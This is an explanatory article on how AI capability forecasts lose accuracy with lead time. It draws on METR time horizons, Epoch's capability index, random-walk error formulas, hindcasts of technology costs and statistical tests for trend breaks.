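# How far ahead AI capability forecasts stay reliable when their predictors weaken or change

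## What capability forecasts predict from, and how their predictors can fail

AI capability forecasts estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main methods: surveying experts, running prediction markets, modelling the growth of computing power and extending past trends. Each method uses something observable today, the predictor, to estimate something nobody can observe yet, the target. The lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, and errors generally grow with it. Causes of progress, such as computing power or research labour, are called drivers. A predictor need not be a driver, and a forecaster can do well for years using one that isn't.

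### One forecast and its assumptions

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her 14 January 2026 forecast of how long a software task the best AI model would manage by the end of that year. She used the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The leading model in January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

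The arithmetic under such a projection is short. If H₀ is today's time horizon, d the doubling time and T the lead time, then

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/d)

Starting from five hours, a doubling time of 196 days gives a projection of 5 × 2^1.86, or about 18 hours, at a lead time of 365 days. But 196 days is only one of three doubling times that METR (2026) reported when it revised its estimates at the end of January. The three differ in how far back their data go, and they lead to very different projections under the same formula.

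| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Five hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 86 hours |

So the forecaster's first assumption, about which stretch of the past resembles the coming year, moves the answer almost fivefold.

Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve they fit. METR fits an exponential, which has a constant doubling time, because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a reason to expect a steeper curve: people handle long projects by splitting them into short ones, so a model that learns to plan and organise may need few new skills to go from a year-long task to a far longer one. A constant doubling time also treats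 every doubling as equally difficult, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the difficulty varies. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

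The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and a correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra's projection also depended on the causes of past growth continuing at the same strength, on a company releasing a suitable model before the year ended, and on METR measuring it, which METR does not promise to do for every model. Finally, it depended on METR's tests still being able to measure that model's time horizon. METR's revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at only five of them.

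In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She relied less on METR's estimate than on the model's results on long tasks. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time.

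### What forecasters try to predict

The simplest target is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. A score can't exceed 100%, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a score is a poor target for forecasts that look further ahead.

METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling, up to a point, by putting tasks of very different lengths on one scale. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% in a stricter version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long a model can work unattended. A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean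 that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

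score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI then rescales the result for publication. This method assumes that one number describes a model, but Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that involves images.

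Other forecasts predict when an event will happen, and the date depends heavily on how the event is defined. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. A forecaster who reads a date off the time-horizon trend has to choose the task length that marks the event. METR chose one month of work, about 167 hours. One expert whom the AI Futures Project consulted about AI coders better than any human gave a range of 16 to 4,000 hours.

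Economic effects, such as productivity or employment, are the furthest removed from what benchmarks measure. METR warns against interpreting an eight-hour time horizon as the ability to automate jobs, because its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers have about as much context as a new hire.

### What forecasters predict from

Calendar time is the easiest predictor to use, and it is surprisingly hard to improve on. Ho and colleagues' capability scores rise along a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year for the best models (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Time predicts capability because the things that improve models have grown along with it.

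Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is one of those things. For models built to the same recipe, Ho and colleagues take capability to rise with the logarithm of compute:

C_m = k log F_m + b

F_m is the training compute, k is the gain from more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Research effort, by people and increasingly by AI systems, increases b. The central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but the estimates for single model families imply anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

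Results on one benchmark can also predict results on another. Ho and colleagues used their combined score to predict METR's time horizons for models held out of the fit, and it accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks that had enough shared models to test. A couple of these, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, had a negative R², which means they predicted worse than guessing the average would have.

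Forecasts usually also draw on expert judgement. The AI Futures Project gave experts and practised forecasters the time-horizon data and asked them to estimate quantities that could not be determined from it, such as the true doubling time and the chance that it would change. Their median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from October 2027 to January 2032.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is worth having if it beats a rule that costs nothing to apply. Such a rule, for example "the past growth rate continues", is a baseline forecast, and skill is the share of its error that the better forecast removes:

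skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. A forecast can miss badly and still have some skill if the baseline misses by more. Suppose the time horizon at the end of 2026 turned out to be 100 hours. Cotra's median of 24 hours would be about 2.06 doublings too low, and the baseline, a plain extrapolation to 18 hours, would be about 2.47 too low. The skill of Cotra's forecast would then be 1 − 2.06/2.47, or about 0.17.

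The Brier score is the usual measure of error for a forecast given as a probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours for the time horizon implies a 20% chance that it ends above 40 hours. If it does, the forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64; if not, it scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

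Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events a 20% chance, and one happens. The average Brier score is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so the forecaster's skill against that baseline is 0.36. The forecaster is also well calibrated, because the stated probability matches how often the events happened. But against a baseline set at the actual 20% rate, the skill is zero. A second forecaster who gave 60% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others would average 0.04, a skill of 0.75 against the same 20% baseline. That improvement comes entirely from telling the five cases apart. In practice, five questions are far too few to establish either calibration or the ability to tell cases apart, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

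### Four ways a predictor fails

A predictor's growth can slow. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that if companies stopped raising training compute, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 on the full trend. A slowdown in compute would also affect forecasts based on calendar time, because they implicitly assume that training compute will keep growing.

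The link between a predictor and its target can weaken even while both keep rising. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. He concludes that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail.

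A predictor can fail when something new starts to drive progress. METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded in November 2026 that progress there on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders cannot check whether AI help was the main cause.

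The test that measures the target can change. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR changed the suite again in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

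### Why a good fit gives no warning

An exponential curve and a logistic curve can be nearly identical early on and diverge widely later. Suppose that time horizons start out doubling every four months but will level off at 100 hours, so that their true path is logistic. When the exponential is at 5 hours, the logistic is at 4.8. That gap is too small to detect, given that METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to over 12. A year later the exponential reaches 40 hours and the logistic 29, and after two years they reach 320 and 76. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve for the same reason, since small differences in data from only the left side of the curve produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

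A similar problem arises when predictors rose together. Ho and colleagues point out that compute and algorithms improved over the same years, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. A model that credits compute with most of the progress can fit the record about as well as one that credits algorithms. The choice between them matters only when compute or algorithms start improving faster or slower, because the two models then give different forecasts.

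Checking a trend's fit to past data more thoroughly does not show that the trend will continue. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times behind METR's estimates in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even though a systematic error in the completion times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is good evidence of how fast time horizons grew, but it helps predict next year's growth only if next year's models improve for the same reasons as earlier ones.

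Ho and colleagues tested a forecast made from the capability scores available at the start of September 2024. They chose that date to get as close to a worst case as they could, because reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear and the data contained none. Every model that then advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A straight line through the earlier scores slightly underestimates capabilities over the following year.

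## How forecast error grows with lead time

Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the capability scores of September 2024 and used it to forecast only a year ahead. Trend forecasts become less accurate with lead time even if the trend doesn't change, and a short calculation gives the rate. This is the favourable case, since a change in the growth rate would add further error.

### The error while the trend holds

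Let y_t be the logarithm of capability in year t. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling, so a time horizon that goes from 5 hours to 10 has risen by 1. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat technological progress as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average growth per year. The shock n_t is everything else that moved capability that year, with a mean of zero and a variance of K². In this model shocks are permanent, so if a new training method puts models half a doubling ahead, later growth starts from the higher level. An ordinary regression on time instead treats shocks as temporary, with the series returning to its old trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that the regression's forecasts were less accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

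After a lead time of τ years, capability has reached

y_(t+τ) = y_t + μτ + (the sum of τ future shocks)

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as μ̂, the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast is therefore y_t + μ̂τ, and subtracting it from the outcome leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ future shocks)

The future shocks are independent and each has variance K², so their sum has variance K²τ. The estimate μ̂ averages m changes that each have variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two variances add up:

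error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from accumulated surprises, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. It makes the typical error grow with the square root of the lead time. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the growth rate from limited data, and it makes the typical error grow in proportion to the lead time. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so someone using six years of data to forecast six years ahead should expect as much error from misjudging the growth rate as from surprises over the next six years.

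In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate K. This multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 when m = 5, and makes very large errors more common than under a normal distribution.

The average of m yearly changes is (y_t − y_(t−m))/m, because the values between the first and last years cancel out. The precision of the estimated growth rate therefore depends on how many years the data cover. Testing four times as many AI models each year would reduce measurement error but would not otherwise make the estimate more precise.

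### When the growth rate changes

Suppose that on the date of the forecast the growth rate changes from μ to μ + δ and stays there. The forecast now has an extra error of δτ, and the mean squared error becomes

K²(τ + τ²/m) + δ²τ²

A longer history reduces the τ²/m term but not the δ²τ² term. The break contributes more error than the accumulated shocks once τ exceeds K²/δ². The error from the break and the error from estimating the growth rate both grow with τ², so the break contributes more at every lead time if δ is larger than K/√m, the standard error of the estimated growth rate. Any break that large eventually becomes the largest source of error.

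If K is half a doubling and the forecast uses six years of data, a change in the trend of half a doubling per year adds more to the squared error than the other two terms combined once the lead time exceeds 1.2 years. A switch from doubling every seven months to doubling every four changes the trend by 1.29 doublings per year. After one year, this adds 1.65 to the squared error, compared with 0.29 from the other two terms combined.

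Breaks can also come later. If the probability of a break is p each year, the probability that the old trend still holds after τ years is (1 − p)^τ. This probability falls below one half in just over three years if p is 20%, and in about six and a half years if p is 10%.

The resulting error depends on when the break comes, since an early break has more time to act. Suppose that breaks come at the start of a year and shift the growth rate up or down by a random amount with mean zero and variance s². A break in the first year acts for τ years and a break in the last year acts for one, so together they add

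p s² (1² + 2² + … + τ²)

to the expected squared error. For long lead times this is roughly p s² τ³/3, which grows with the cube of the lead time. Farmer and Lafond point out in a footnote that a drift which varies over time can easily produce errors that grow faster than τ². The table below uses K = 0.5, m = 6, p = 20% and s = 0.5. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for AI. The middle columns are in squared doublings.

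| Lead time | Chance the old trend still holds | Error from shocks | From the estimated growth rate | From breaks | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 64% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 33% | 1.25 | 1.04 | 2.75 | 4.7 |
| 10 years | 11% | 2.50 | 4.17 | 19.25 | 34 |

Without the breaks, the typical error at ten years would be a factor of 6. Breaks account for about 15% of the squared error at one year and three quarters of it at ten. A forecaster's good record on one-year forecasts is therefore weak evidence that their ten-year forecasts will be accurate, because breaks have had little time to affect the one-year forecasts.

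### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the no-break formula against the history of technologies. They forecast unit costs, so progress appears as a negative drift. They started with 66 cost series covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate, which excluded crude oil and nuclear electricity, among others.

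They then made forecasts from points in the past, which they call hindcasting. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of data, which gives five yearly changes, estimated the drift and K from those changes, and forecast every later year in the series. They then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the estimated K of its technology so that they could pool errors for volatile technologies, such as hard disks, with errors for steady ones, such as American milk.

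Errors grew with lead time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between the shocks of neighbouring years, and replace the shock n_t with

v_t + θv_(t−1)

where the v's are independent with variance σ². A good year is now followed by some carry-over, so surprises partly reinforce each other. The error variance becomes

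σ²[(1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

and K² equals (1 + θ²)σ². They chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors best. With five yearly changes and the same K, this hardly affects the expected squared error one year ahead, but it raises it by about 40% at two years and 70% at ten. The corrected model fits well from three years to twenty. At one and two years the observed errors are still a bit too large, though within the range that chance would allow.

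θ is the model's weak point. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the correlation directly from the cost series, they got an average of about 0.25, and with that value the model failed their statistical test. So something besides carry-over probably enlarged the errors. Changes in growth rates are an obvious candidate, since the model leaves them out and Farmer and Lafond say several of their series clearly contain them.

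Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks in technology costs happen, but are not so large or so common as to prevent forecasting. When they estimated the drift from longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank about as much as they would if growth rates were constant. If growth rates had changed often and by a lot, the older data would have been misleading.

That conclusion may be a little too favourable, because the study chose its 53 technologies by looking at each full series, including the years it went on to forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would improve steadily. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at longer lead times, although this tendency was not statistically significant for lead times up to 11 years.

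Their forecast for solar modules shows how wide the ranges are. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, in natural logarithms. By 2030 the drift alone would lower the price by 1.7 log units, or about 82%. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 at that lead time. The forecast therefore implies about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013, since such a price would be at least 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast.

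Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms, and this line accounted for 87% of the variation. AI time horizons that double every 196 days grow faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data. If the line extended that far, K would be about 1.4 doublings a year, nearly three times the 0.5 in the table above. Costs and time horizons are different quantities, so this is only a reason to suspect that 0.5 is too low.

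*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests the best-known alternative to forecasting from calendar time, a model in which costs fall as cumulative production grows. The model's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time alone, and in the vast majority of cases the two erred in the same direction by a similar amount. When two predictors have grown together, forecasts based on them can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement justifies less confidence than it seems to.

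### Why AI is a harder case

The cost series often had only 15 or 20 yearly points, so Farmer and Lafond had to pool series from 53 technologies to run their tests. METR's time horizons start in 2019, which gives at most seven yearly changes, and there is no similar collection of technologies to pool them with.

Many forecasters would shorten the series further because they think only recent growth is informative. Using two yearly changes instead of six raises the error variance at a lead time of two years from 2.7K² to 4K², before counting any benefit from the fresher data. Whether that benefit outweighs the added variance depends on how large the break was and how confidently one can detect it, which the next section covers.

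The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be such a break. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks has been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent break is a return to normal. In the formula's terms, METR can't tell how much of the difference is δ and how much is estimation error in μ̂.

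The scale of measurement can also produce apparent breaks. If models' underlying ability had improved at a constant pace, they would have passed quickly through the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and their time horizons would have seemed to accelerate and then slow down. Extrapolating from the period of fast growth would project this distortion forward as if it were a real growth rate.

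### Errors in the level and errors in the date

A forecaster might want to predict when a time horizon of 16 hours today will reach 167 hours, METR's work-month, without knowing whether it doubles every four months or every seven. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time for METR's earlier chart, and seven months is slightly slower than the 196 days METR estimated from all models since 2019.

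| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon after 12 months | 128 hours | 53 hours | factor of 2.4 |
| Time horizon after 24 months | 1,024 hours | 172 hours | factor of 5.9 |
| Reaches 167 hours after | 13.5 months | 24 months | about 10 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about growth puts their predictions for the level in two years a factor of six apart and their dates for the first work-month task ten months apart. The ratio between their predicted levels doubles about every nine months, so that gap grows exponentially. The gap between their dates is the number of doublings still needed, here 3.38, times the difference between their doubling times, so it grows only in proportion to how many doublings away the target is.

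The error in a milestone's forecast date equals the error in time horizon, measured in doublings, multiplied by the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that all time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. That would move the date by about five months if time horizons double every four months, and by more than eight if they double every seven. The shift is the same whether the milestone is one year away or ten, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the growth rate.

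A bias that varied with task length would also distort the doubling time, so the resulting forecast error would grow with lead time. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR's more skilled testers worked on the harder tasks, which would create such a bias, and has asked METR for the data to check.

The slower the growth, the more a given error in the forecast capability level shifts the forecast date. Suppose the doubling time lengthened from seven months to 24. A year later, the time horizon would be 23 hours instead of 53, a difference of a factor of 2.3, but the 167-hour milestone would move from two years away to almost seven. If growth stopped, the milestone would never be reached, even if the error in the level was small at first.

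Uncertainty about the growth rate also makes forecast dates lopsided. Suppose the central estimate is a doubling every seven months, or 1.71 doublings a year, and the true rate could be 50% lower or 50% higher. A milestone forecast for 24 months away could then arrive after 47 months or after 16, which is 23 months late but only 8 months early. A forecaster who gives a date "plus or minus a year" has probably not accounted for this asymmetry.

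### The limit of skill

Economists judge how far ahead forecasting makes sense by comparing a forecast's error with a baseline's. The limit of skill is the longest lead time at which the forecast still beats the baseline.

Weather forecasting has known such limits for decades. Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, gives about ten days for forecasts of how far daily temperature will depart from its seasonal norm, and set out to find the equivalent for economic data. His baseline is the average of the series. For a lead time of s periods he defines

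C(s) = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the average)

which is the skill score with the average as baseline. The limit, which he calls the content horizon, comes where C(s) reaches zero. He found it at about two quarters for GDP growth, 24 months for Canadian inflation and 40 months for American inflation.

For a series that fluctuates around an average, the limit exists because the present value has less and less bearing on later ones. Suppose that each period the series keeps 80% of its distance from the average and adds a new shock. If the model's parameters are known, C(s) is 0.8^(2s), which falls from 0.64 one period ahead to 0.11 at five periods and 0.01 at ten. In practice the parameters have to be estimated, and errors in them can make forecasts at long lead times slightly worse than the plain average, so skill in Galbraith's simulations falls a little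 below zero. Where skill approaches zero without ever reaching it, he suggests using a small positive threshold instead.

Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring predictability*, do without an external baseline. They compare the expected loss of a forecast j periods ahead with that of a forecast of the same series k periods ahead, where k is much longer:

P = 1 − (expected loss at j ÷ expected loss at k)

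The loss can be the squared error or any other penalty for being wrong. In a working-paper version, Diebold and Kilian set k at 40 quarters and applied the measure to American private investment. Predictability was close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% after a year and essentially zero beyond two years. Among its components, changes in business inventories were unpredictable after a year, while investment in buildings and other structures was still more than 20% predictable after five. Likewise, a limit on forecasting skill found for one measure of AI progress may not apply to another.

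Estimates like these have sampling error, so a forecast may seem to beat the average by luck. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, use hypothesis tests to find the limit. They test the hypothesis that the forecast at lead time h is no more accurate than the average, first for h = 1, then h = 2, and so on, until they fail to reject it. The limit is the last lead time before that.

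The test has two versions. One compares the mean squared forecast error with the variance of the outcomes. The other regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is positive, meaning that higher forecasts tend to go with higher outcomes. Both need only the forecasts and outcomes, so they also work for surveys of experts whose reasoning nobody can see.

Breitung and Knüppel applied the tests to the average forecasts of professional economists for the euro area and seven large economies from 1996 to 2016, with lead times of up to six quarters. The median limit for GDP growth was 1.5 quarters in the test that compares errors and 2 in the regression test. For consumer price inflation it was 3 quarters in both, partly because a yearly inflation rate includes quarters that are already over when the forecast is made. Overall, they found that the forecasts contained little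 information beyond two to four quarters. Official forecasts extend much further ahead. Breitung and Knüppel (2018) note in *The trouble with predictions* that Eurosystem staff have published projections for up to three years ahead since 2016.

Breitung and Knüppel initially excluded the periods around large increases in Japan's value-added tax. When they included them, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative at all six quarterly horizons, because governments announce tax changes well in advance. Knowing about a scheduled event can keep forecasts informative much further ahead than the past values of the series alone would allow. Data centres already under construction might similarly extend the range of AI forecasts, at least for training compute.

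A short forecasting limit may also just reflect a weak test. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series whose forecasts keep some skill at every lead time. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests most often put the limit at one period and found skill up to four periods in only 1% to 3% of cases. The limit also applies only to the forecasting method tested, since a method that used more information might predict further ahead.

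### A baseline for a series that keeps rising

None of this transfers directly to AI capability, because capability has no stable average. The average time horizon of all models since 2019 is far below today's, and a forecaster who predicted a return to it would make a larger error every year. Beating a forecast of the average is therefore not evidence of skill. Breitung and Knüppel show that for series without a stable average, the skill score against the average approaches 1 as data accumulate, whether or not the forecast contains any information about future changes.

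Diebold and Kilian's measure remains valid for a rising series as long as k is finite, but it only compares forecast errors at two lead times, j and k. For a pure random walk, P equals 1 − j/k, so a forecast one year ahead is "90% predictable" relative to one ten years ahead. The figure is high only because errors accumulate over time, even though the yearly changes of a random walk are completely unpredictable.

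The usual replacement for the average is a forecast of no change, but this is still too easy to beat for a series that grows as fast as AI capability. The no-change forecast has a squared error of μ²τ² from the growth it leaves out, plus K²τ from shocks that affect every forecast. A trend forecast replaces μ²τ² with K²τ²/m. If growth has been clearly distinguishable from zero, μ² is larger than K²/m, so the trend forecast has a smaller error at every lead time.

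At a lead time of ten years, the trend forecast has a skill of 0.92 relative to a forecast of no change, but its typical error is a factor of 34. These figures assume the illustrative values from the earlier table and a doubling time of seven months. A forecast can have high skill and still be too inaccurate to use, so anyone who wants to act on it also has to decide how large an error they can tolerate. If they can tolerate a factor of two, the forecast is usable up to about two years ahead under the same assumptions.

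If growth can stop permanently, there is a lead time beyond which a trend forecast no longer beats a forecast of no change. For example, growth might be perfectly steady until it stops, with a 20% chance of stopping each year. The trend forecast's error is then the growth that fails to happen, and the no-change forecast's error is the growth that does happen. The trend forecast has the lower expected squared error as long as growth is expected to last for more than half the lead time, which is true for lead times of up to about seven years. With a 10% chance of stopping each year, it is true for up to about fifteen years.

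A more demanding baseline assumes that the past growth rate continues, so a forecaster has to predict changes in growth to beat it. Breitung and Knüppel similarly advise that, when a series has no stable average, forecasts should be tested on the changes from one period to the next, which do have one. For example, if a forecaster predicts that AI time horizons will double three times next year instead of the usual number, the test is whether the forecaster's departures from the average tend to be right. The average should include only data available when the forecast was made, and Breitung and Knüppel (2021) added a version of their test with such a baseline.

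A plain extrapolation has zero skill against this baseline because the two are the same forecast. Expert judgement, models of compute growth and causal models of AI research show skill only if they forecast more accurately than the baseline, and so far there are too few outcomes to test them this way. Breitung and Knüppel had up to 79 quarters of forecasts and still considered small samples a main limitation of their method, while the time-horizon record contains at most seven separate yearly outcomes.

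## Statistical tests of whether a predictor still works

Anyone who extrapolates a trend assumes that its growth rate hasn't changed. A year of unusually fast growth might be an ordinary shock or the start of a new rate, and forecasts that assume one soon diverge from forecasts that assume the other. Since 1960, economists have developed tests to distinguish the two cases. Some test whether a relationship has changed, others test whether forecasts based on it have become worse, and the results can differ.

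### Testing for a change in the growth rate

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. It needs a suspected break date from outside the data, such as the day a law took effect. The forecaster fits one line to the whole series, then a separate line to each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

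F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between the data and the line) for the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the separate lines. Each line has k coefficients, and there are n observations. A large F is evidence of a break.

In the random walk with drift from the previous section, the test reduces to a comparison of average growth before and after the date. Suppose there are m₁ yearly changes before it and m₂ after it, with shocks of known variance K². Then

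W = (μ̂₂ − μ̂₁)² ÷ [K²(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)]

If the growth rate hasn't changed, W exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. In the earlier example, the doubling time switches from seven months to four, with K at half a doubling and six years of data before the switch. If the averages come out at their true values, W is about 5.7 one year after the switch, which is enough to detect the break.

Forecasters rarely know the date of a break in advance. If they pick it from the chart, they tend to pick the date that makes the difference look largest, and a threshold of 3.84 is then too low. Donald Andrews solved this in 1993 by calculating the statistic for every candidate date, taking the largest value and working out how large that maximum gets by chance. For a single coefficient, the 5% threshold rises to about 8.7 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. In the example, W passes that threshold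 only after two years, when it reaches 9.9, so not knowing the date delays detection by about a year. Both thresholds assume large samples, so they are only approximate for eight yearly changes. The search also can't find a break in the most recent 14 months, the period forecasters most want to check, because it leaves out the last 15% of the eight-year series.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total squared residuals, then tests whether one more break significantly improves the fit. Each segment needs a minimum length, so a series as short as METR's time horizons can support one or two breaks at most.

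The CUSUM test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975, does not require candidate dates for a change. It forecasts each observation from the earlier ones, divides the error by its expected size and keeps a running total. While the relationship is stable, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a speed-up, the errors are mostly positive, and the total climbs until it crosses a limit. The test can miss a speed-up followed by a slowdown, because their errors can cancel out.

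Continuously monitoring a trend raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on twelve independent occasions, gives at least one false alarm 46% of the time. In 1996, Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed monitoring tests with wider limits, which keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% however long the monitoring lasts but take longer to detect a real change.

### Testing the forecasts themselves

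All of these tests concern how well a line fits data that the forecaster already has. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, test whether forecasts are less accurate than that fit would suggest. For each forecast they calculate a surprise loss:

surprise loss = squared error of the forecast − average squared error in the data used to fit it

If the relationship still works, surprise losses should average close to zero. The test statistic is the average surprise loss over n forecasts, multiplied by √n and divided by a standard deviation that allows for correlation between errors. A significantly positive value indicates a forecast breakdown.

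Epoch AI's capability scores give a rough example. Five models set successive records on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A straight line fitted to their scores, as Epoch AI lists them in 2026, rises 2.3 points a year and has an average squared error of 0.9. Extending the line to December 2024 gives a best score of about 130, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, a squared error of about 165. One forecast is too few for a formal test. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to a longer history, which ran up to September 2024 and included the fast growth before GPT-4, and it underestimated the following year only slightly. Whether a trend seems to have broken down can therefore depend on the start date the forecaster chooses.

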